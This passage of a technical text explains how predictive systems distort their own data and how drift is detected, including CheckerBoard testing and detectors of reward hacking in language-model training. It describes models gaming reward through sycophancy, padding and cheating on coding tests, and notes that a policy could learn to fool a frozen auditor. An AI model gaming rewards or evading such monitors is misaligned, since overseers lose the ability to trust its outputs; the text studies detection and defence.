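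Waggoner proposes adding random changes to the decoder, modeling the user's learning as a hidden state with limits on how it evolves, or running longer experiments and restarting the decoder less often. Random changes would provide variation that doesn't depend on the user, but they wouldn't rule out the possibility that the user's strategy changes within each window. To rule that out, researchers would need to assume that users change gradually, an assumption the hidden-state model makes explicit. Random changes might also alter what users learn, which would make them part of the intervention as well as a way to measure its effect.

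### Learning the effect of predictions from logs

A bank faces the feedback problem when it tries to learn how its predictions affect borrowers. In the earlier lending example, the stable model predicted a 63.3% chance of default for people with a missed payment, and 63.3% of them defaulted. The missed payment itself may account for 10 of the 13.3 points above 50%, and the higher interest rate that followed the prediction for the other 3.3. Or the missed payment may account for all 13.3. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, but if the bank raised its prediction to 70%, the default rate would rise to 65% under the first explanation and stay at 63.3% under the second.

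Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that this problem is general. They wanted to find the function

M(x, ŷ) = average outcome for people with features x if the model's prediction is set to ŷ

A *deterministic* model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, so the bank sees only one value of ŷ for each x. A rule that ignores the prediction can therefore fit the data as well as the true rule. In the same way, the controller with k = 1 always gave the same dose for the same reading.

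Retraining provides some variation, much like changing k. In the lending example, borrowers who missed a payment defaulted at a rate of 62.5% under the first model and 63.1% under the second. If nothing else had changed, the bank could calculate the effect of its predictions from this difference. But it would need about 50,000 such borrowers in each round for the difference to be about twice its standard error, and a small change in the economy could easily hide it. As retraining converges, the models stop changing and this variation disappears.

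Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which logs are sufficient. In all three, the log must include the prediction each person received, and the model must affect only the outcomes, and only through its predictions. This excludes cases where applicants change their details to get a better score.

The first is randomness in the predictions, which the bank might add to protect privacy. The bank can then learn what would happen under any new model whose predictions fall within the range it has already tried for similar people, so small random changes support only small updates to the model. Randomising the interest rates would also work, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents lenders from doing so.

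The second is a prediction formula more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

prediction = x² + x

outcome = 2x + 0.5 × prediction

In the log, the outcome equals 2.5x + 0.5x². If the bank knows that the direct effect of x is a straight line, the curved part must come from the prediction, which gives the 0.5. But if the direct effect could also be curved, the log no longer gives a unique answer. The straight-line assumption is strong, since banks often use complex models because they suspect the relation they are predicting is complex.

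The third is a prediction with only a few possible values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but get different labels, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures the label's effect, assuming nothing else changes abruptly there. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, the bank must also assume that the label's effect doesn't depend on their other features.

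Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions using census data on income and simulated effects of prediction. When one of the conditions held, estimates that included the old model's prediction as an input still worked under a new model. Those estimates were worse than ones without it when none of the conditions held. The simulations satisfied the theory's assumptions, so they don't show how often real logs satisfy them. The team recommends using such estimates for small, gradual updates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also consider identifiability an important practical obstacle, and suggest developing tests that could detect an effect of prediction without fully identifying it.

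Randomisation can help the bank more than it did in the dosing model, because the bank can directly observe how reliably people repay on ordinary terms. If it assigns those terms at random, it learns how reliably similar applicants repay on average. A hospital's holdout group works in the same way. An anaesthetist can randomise the dose of propofol, but the index does not directly measure consciousness at any dose.

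## Methods for detecting drift while the system is running

A pump that holds BIS at 50 shows the same display whether or not 50 still indicates unconsciousness. Ordinary monitoring checks that a signal stays within its expected range, but the controller is designed to keep it there. Such monitoring can detect a broken controller, but not a change in what the signal indicates.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes failures in which every installed measurement looks normal. The blindness is *incidental* if a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, as in a bank that records defaults but never compares them with its predictions. It is *structural* if nothing computed from the available signals could reveal the failure, as in the dosing model, where two different drugs produce the same readings. Adding a monitor fixes incidental blindness, but structural blindness needs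 a new kind of measurement. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented system failures as silent. The sample is small, and the classification treats some kinds of failure as silent by definition.

### Why a change in the data does not reveal its cause

Standard drift detectors compare recent data with older data and raise an alarm when the two differ. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) points out that *concept drift* is usually defined as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which does not specify which part of the process changed.

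One of their examples is a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, but nobody records severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of treated patients with mild disease recover, as do 50% of those with severe disease. If half of the treated patients have severe disease, 70% recover overall. If that share rises to 80%, only 58% recover, although the treatment works as well as before. Growing resistance to the drug could produce the same fall. A detector that monitors only treatments and recoveries would raise the same alarm in both cases, but only the resistance would result from the doctors' own actions.

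Other detectors track a model's error rate and can miss a self-confirming loop, because the loop makes the model's predictions more accurate. In the radiotherapy example, the model's AUC rose as more patients died.

### CheckerBoard detection

To find out whether predictions are changing the data, someone has to change the predictions. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, do this on a fixed schedule, with a method they call CheckerBoard detection. Suppose a bank scales its applicants' incomes from −1 to 1. With the default settings, the test works as follows:

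1. The bank ignores its model and predicts "will repay" for everyone above 0 and "will default" for everyone below.
2. After 1,000 applicants, which make up one trial, it swaps the two labels. It keeps swapping them every 1,000 applicants.
3. It compares the first 100 applicants in each trial with the last 100. For each class, it records the change in the density of cases that the pattern predicted correctly, and the change for cases that it predicted incorrectly.
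4. After 100,000 applicants, it has 100 changes of each kind. A Mann-Whitney test ranks them all and checks whether one kind tends to rank higher.

Suppose reliable borrowers are equally common at high and low incomes, and people apply more often when others like them get loans. While high earners have the favourable label, the number of reliable high earners might rise from 25 in the first 100 applicants to 35 in the last 100, while the number of reliable low earners falls from 25 to 15. When the bank swaps the labels, the trend reverses. A recession could also change the mix by bringing in more low earners, but that change would not reverse every time the bank swapped the labels.

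Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 50 runs at each setting. Whenever a case received the prediction its class responds to, the simulator made similar cases slightly more or less common. The table gives the share of runs that raised an alarm in two of their experiments.

| Strength of feedback | Only one class responds | Predictions make similar cases rarer |
|---|---|---|
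| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 94% |

The method reliably finds strong feedback, but at the weakest setting it raises no more alarms than it does with no feedback at all.

Across the experiments, the false-alarm rate in runs without feedback ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they set the test's significance level at 1%. One likely reason for the excess is that the Mann-Whitney test assumes the two kinds of change are independent, but both come from the same windows of data, so a rise in one tends to accompany a fall in the other. If every rise in one came with an equal fall in the other, the real false-alarm rate would be about 7% for each class. Often only one class raised the false alarm, so requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms but would miss feedback that affects only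 one class.

Longer trials make detection more likely because feedback has more time to build up. But they leave fewer trials to compare, and they work badly if outside events disrupt the data more than once per trial. A gradual outside change can also make the test give a wrong result if it moves a group of cases across the income boundary during a trial.

A bank would prefer to keep using its real model for most applicants. In the simulations, this worked well only when the real model had no influence of its own. Gower-Winter and colleagues could give a model that guessed at random up to 75% of cases before detection dropped much. With a model that always predicted one class above 0 and the other below, detection was already falling at 25%. That model soon pushed the data to a stable state, leaving little further change to detect. A bank whose retrained model has already settled could therefore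 get no alarm, even though the model's predictions still shape its data. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the pattern alone and gradually phasing in the model.

ADWIN, a standard detector that monitors the inputs, detected the feedback from this fixed model more reliably than CheckerBoard at every strength except the lowest. But those simulations contained no other kind of drift, so they didn't test whether ADWIN could distinguish feedback from other causes. DDM, which monitors the error rate, missed the feedback every time.

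No public dataset with known feedback exists, so the team added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on the water quality and loan data, except when the feedback was weakest, but failed on the credit-card fraud data. Only 0.172% of those transactions were fraudulent, so only about one in six windows of 100 transactions would contain any fraud.

The test also detects only one kind of effect, a change in which cases arrive. If a high interest rate causes defaults immediately, defaults will be equally common at the start and end of a trial, and comparing the two windows will not reveal the effect. The bank could still find it in the same data by comparing default rates among similar people under the two labels.

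### The cost of arbitrary predictions

If the two classes are equally common, about half of the pattern's predictions are wrong, so the full test would give about 50,000 people a wrong prediction. Using the real model for 75% of cases would reduce that to about 12,500, plus the model's own mistakes.

Deliberate misclassification may be acceptable for film recommendations. In a hospital, it would mean sending sepsis alerts for healthy patients and withholding them from patients in danger. A holdout group is milder because staff treating those patients have no score rather than a false one. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that deliberate misclassification will sometimes be unethical or impractical, and that those settings need another method. A bank could limit the swaps to applicants near its cutoff, where the decision is already close, but it would then learn about feedback only among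 those applicants.

### Detectors for reward models

Unlike anaesthetists, developers of language models can edit an answer and score it again, or examine the reward model's internals while it scores.

One group of detectors looks for answers unlike those the policy gave before training. *InfoRM* (2024) describes a reward model that compresses each answer into a list of numbers, keeping what helps to predict human preferences and discarding as much else as possible. When researchers plot these numbers, the original answers form a cloud, and over-optimised answers tend to lie outside it. The *Cluster Separation Index* measures how far the new answers have moved:

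index = sum over clusters of (number of answers × distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest original answer)

If 90 new answers form a cluster at a distance of 1 and 10 form another at a distance of 20, the index is (90 × 1) + (10 × 20) = 290. If all 100 had stayed at a distance of 1, it would be 100. In one training run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

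The same team later replaced the index with a statistical test in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The test measures each answer's distance from the centre of the cloud in units of the cloud's own spread. For example, with two independent dimensions, an answer that is 3 standard deviations out in one and 1 in the other has a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10. Only about 0.7% of original answers would be that far out, so the test flags it at a threshold of 1%. If nothing has changed, about 1% of answers should be flagged. In experiments with four language models, the flagged share stayed low early in training against ordinary reward models and then rose sharply.

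GPT-4 supplied the ground truth for both measures by labelling answers as over-optimised if they were excessively cautious, strayed from the request, or were repetitive or padded. The flagged answers matched these labels well, but the labels didn't cover flattery or confident mistakes, so the match is little evidence that the method detects them. A policy that learned to write much better answers would also move away from the cloud, so distance doesn't always indicate poor quality. The method depends on InfoRM's compressed representation, because outliers in an ordinary reward model don't reliably indicate over-optimisation. However, developers can train an InfoRM model just to monitor a policy that is learning from another reward.

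Stress tests don't need access to a model's internals. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes making controlled changes to an output and checking that its meaning has stayed the same. If removing the bold type and bullet points from an answer greatly lowers its score, the score depended heavily on formatting. Testers can catch only the shortcuts they think to look for, and they need new tests for each field.

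The study scored these tests against human labels. Among 2,156 episodes from reinforcement-learning agents, experts agreed with 78.4% of the alarms (the precision), and the tests caught 81.7% of the gaming that the experts had found (the recall). For 1,200 outputs from language models, precision was 74.2% and recall was 78.6%. Warnings also tended to come before quality declined.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a "Hacker" model to find shortcuts that get high scores from a fixed reward model. An "Auditor", a small neural network, uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the chance that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so both improve.

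The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious answers by the Hacker. A high score alone doesn't make an answer suspicious, because the Hacker sometimes writes good answers. Beigi and colleagues use this formula:

suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess reward

The excess reward is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by how far the preferred answer outscores a rejected one. If the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected answer 1 and the Hacker's answer 4, the excess reward is 2. Alignment reaches its maximum of 1 when going from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer changes the reward model's internal activity in the same direction as going from the rejected answer to the preferred one. With an excess reward of 2 and an alignment of 0.25, the suspicion is 1.5.

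Across tests for sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on coding tasks, the Auditor's average AUC was 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length also detected the other fairly well (0.75 to 0.77), but transfer to or from coding was poor (0.55 to 0.62). In a separate test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, the reward model's average scores for the two groups were almost the same (0.91 and 0.89), while the Auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21.

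That comparison may overstate the Auditor's performance. Beigi and colleagues took the Auditor's positive examples from the same preference dataset as the genuine answers, so the Auditor may have partly learned to recognise an answer's source. They also report much lower error rates among high-reward answers, such as 6.8% false positives and 8.6% false negatives for sycophancy. Those rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so performance seems to depend on which answers are in the test.

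Even the better error rates would produce many false alarms if exploits were rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers were exploits, the Auditor would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 65 genuine answers. An alarm therefore justifies a closer look at an answer but doesn't prove that it used a shortcut.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three simpler checks with human review on coding tasks: tests hidden from the model, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

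A less developed idea is to compare hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model's layers produce as it processes an answer. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states were more alike for two answers with the same human preference label than for two with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. Answers with similar hidden states also tended to have similar reward scores, so two answers with similar hidden states but very different scores might be a sign of drift. However, Huang and colleagues use hidden states to update the reward model, not to detect drift. Agreement between hidden states and reward scores also doesn't prove that an answer is good, because the scores themselves may have drifted.

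| Detector | Measured result | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Latent outliers | Sharp rise late in training | GPT-4's labels |
| Stress tests, reinforcement-learning agents | 78.4% precision, 81.7% recall | Experts' labels |
| Stress tests, language models | 74.2% precision, 78.6% recall | Human labels |
| Adversarial auditing | Average AUC of 0.82 | Preferred answers and verified exploits |
| Hidden-state similarity | Correlation only | Preference labels and reward scores |

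### Audits outside the loop

An audit measure avoids the main weakness of these detectors, which is that they rely on the signal's own behaviour to show whether it has failed. For a language model, auditors could show people the new model's answer and a reference answer to the same prompt, without saying which is which, and ask which is better. The new model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

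Auditors should choose most of the cases at random. If they examine only the cases that a detector flags, they won't learn what it misses. To test for drift, they should also compare cases from different times that have the same reading. If answers with a reward of 8 won 70% of their comparisons last month and win 60% now, the meaning of the score has changed, even if answers have improved on average. Repeating some old comparisons helps show whether the judges' standards have changed.

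The number of judgements depends mainly on the size of the change that matters. To test whether a win rate has fallen from 50% to p, auditors need about

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (0.5 − p)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall to 40% takes about 190 judgements, and detecting a fall to 45% takes about 780, because halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number needed.

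These figures apply only if the 50% is a fixed standard and the judgements are independent. If auditors have to measure the win rate in both periods, they need about 1,560 judgements in each to detect the same five-point fall. If the standard is fixed but each person makes ten judgements, and any two by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, they need about 1,130 judgements instead of 780.

Rare events are much harder to audit. If 0.15% of surgical patients recall being awake during surgery, detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 6,600 operations, so a single hospital could not quickly detect a fault in its pumps from what patients remember.

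An audit can show that a signal has drifted, but not why. Finding the cause usually requires varying the intervention, for example with holdout groups or sham feedback, and even then some explanations can't be told apart.

### Repeated checks and late results

Auditors who repeat a test every week will eventually get a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent data each week, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. CheckerBoard detection avoids this by running a single test at the end, but a bank would have to wait for 100,000 applicants before getting a result.

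Sequential methods accumulate evidence instead. One such method is the *cumulative sum*. To detect a fall in win rate from 50% to 45%, auditors keep a running total. They add log(0.55 ÷ 0.50), about 0.095, for each comparison the model loses and subtract log(0.50 ÷ 0.45), about 0.105, for each one it wins, never letting the total go below zero. The total tends to fall towards zero at a win rate of 50% and to climb at 45%.

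If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 4, a false alarm will occur about once every 11,000 judgements on average, and the method will detect a real fall to 45% after about 630 judgements. At 100 judgements a week, that means one false alarm about every two years and a typical delay of six weeks. Lowering the threshold to 3 would cut the delay to about four weeks, but false alarms would occur about every eight months.

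No statistical method can make up for an audit result that arrives late. If a bank retrains its model every month and needs a year to see who defaults, it will have replaced the model twelve times before it can fully judge the first version. In the Moffitt cancer trial, waiting for scans kept some men on the drug after their PSA had halved.

A faster measure can help, such as whether a borrower misses the first payment. But this measure is also a proxy, and the intervention may affect it differently from the final outcome. A more cautious option is to change the system no faster than audit results arrive, which slows improvements as well as mistakes.

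### What each method can catch

| Method | What it needs | Drift it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drift detector | Past and recent data | Any route that visibly changes the data or errors | The cause, and drift that leaves the data looking normal |
| CheckerBoard | Freedom to vary predictions, and true outcomes | Predictions that change which cases arrive, including some shortcuts | Direct signal effects, changed relations and immediate outcome change |
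| Latent outliers | A specially trained reward model and the original answers | Shortcuts that produce unusual answers | Shortcuts that resemble ordinary answers |
| Stress tests | Freedom to edit outputs and score them again | Shortcuts the testers anticipated | Unexpected shortcuts |
| Adversarial auditing | Access to the reward model's internals | Shortcuts like those the Hacker found | New kinds of shortcut, and errors in people's preferences |
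| Hidden-state similarity | Access to the policy's internals | Possibly some shortcuts | Unknown |
| Hidden tests or a separate judge | A second measure | Shortcuts that work only on the original test | Errors that both measures share |
| Holdout group | Freedom to withhold the intervention | Outcome change | Direct signal effects, if the outcome is itself a disturbed signal |
| Audit outside the loop | A second measure that the intervention doesn't disturb | Direct signal effects, changed relations and shortcuts | The cause, small or rare changes, and outcome change without a holdout group |

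The methods for reward models are all designed to find shortcuts, so they would not help with a paralysing drug that lowers BIS or a cancer drug that reduces PSA per cell. CheckerBoard would not help either, so detecting drift in these cases requires a second measurement.

### When a detector becomes part of the loop

Once developers have a detector, they may want to penalise whatever it flags. Beigi and colleagues do this by multiplying the reward by the Auditor's estimate, raised to a power:

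new reward = old reward × (estimated chance that the answer is genuine)^γ

With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 falls to about 0.71 if the Auditor's estimate is 0.89, and to about 0.04 if the estimate is 0.21. The policy now gains from answers that score highly with both the reward model and the Auditor, which can be good answers or exploits that the Auditor fails to detect.

So far, the approach works well. These are Beigi and colleagues' results for a language model with 8 billion parameters.

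| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The model was also about as helpful as after ordinary training, and slightly better at coding problems. This is good evidence of a real benefit, because the measures in the table don't come from the Auditor. However, the model cheated on coding tests almost five times as often as before training, which means many exploits still earned reward.

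Miao and colleagues also used their detector in training, by lowering each answer's reward in proportion to its distance from the cloud. They cite the low share of outliers afterwards as confirmation that the method works, but penalizing distance would reduce that share even if answers didn't improve. Their comparisons judged by GPT-4 are better evidence. For one model, answers trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons on a harmlessness test and lost 16.3%, with the rest tied. On a helpfulness test, they won only 28.2% and lost 24.2%.

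There is little evidence on how long a detector stays valid under this pressure. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor before using it in training, arguing that training against the Hacker has made it robust to the milder pressure of ordinary training. Their results support this for the training runs they measured. But while the Hacker was learning, they had to update the Auditor whenever the Hacker began to fool it, and they kept old exploits in its training data so that it would still detect them. A policy that trained against the frozen Auditor for long enough might learn to fool it too.

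Updating the detector alongside the policy can also fail. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The method of Huang and colleagues carries this risk because it updates the reward model after every round by treating the highest-scoring answer in each group as better and the lowest-scoring as worse. If the reward model already overrates flattery, these updates can reinforce the error.

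Developers can keep one audit out of training, but it loses some of its value if they use it to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 versions that are all exactly as good as the reference, and audit each with 200 judgements. Chance alone will give the best-scoring version a win rate of about 57% on average. As in the hiring test, measuring again would show that the high score was luck, because with new prompts and judges the win rate should fall back to about 50%.
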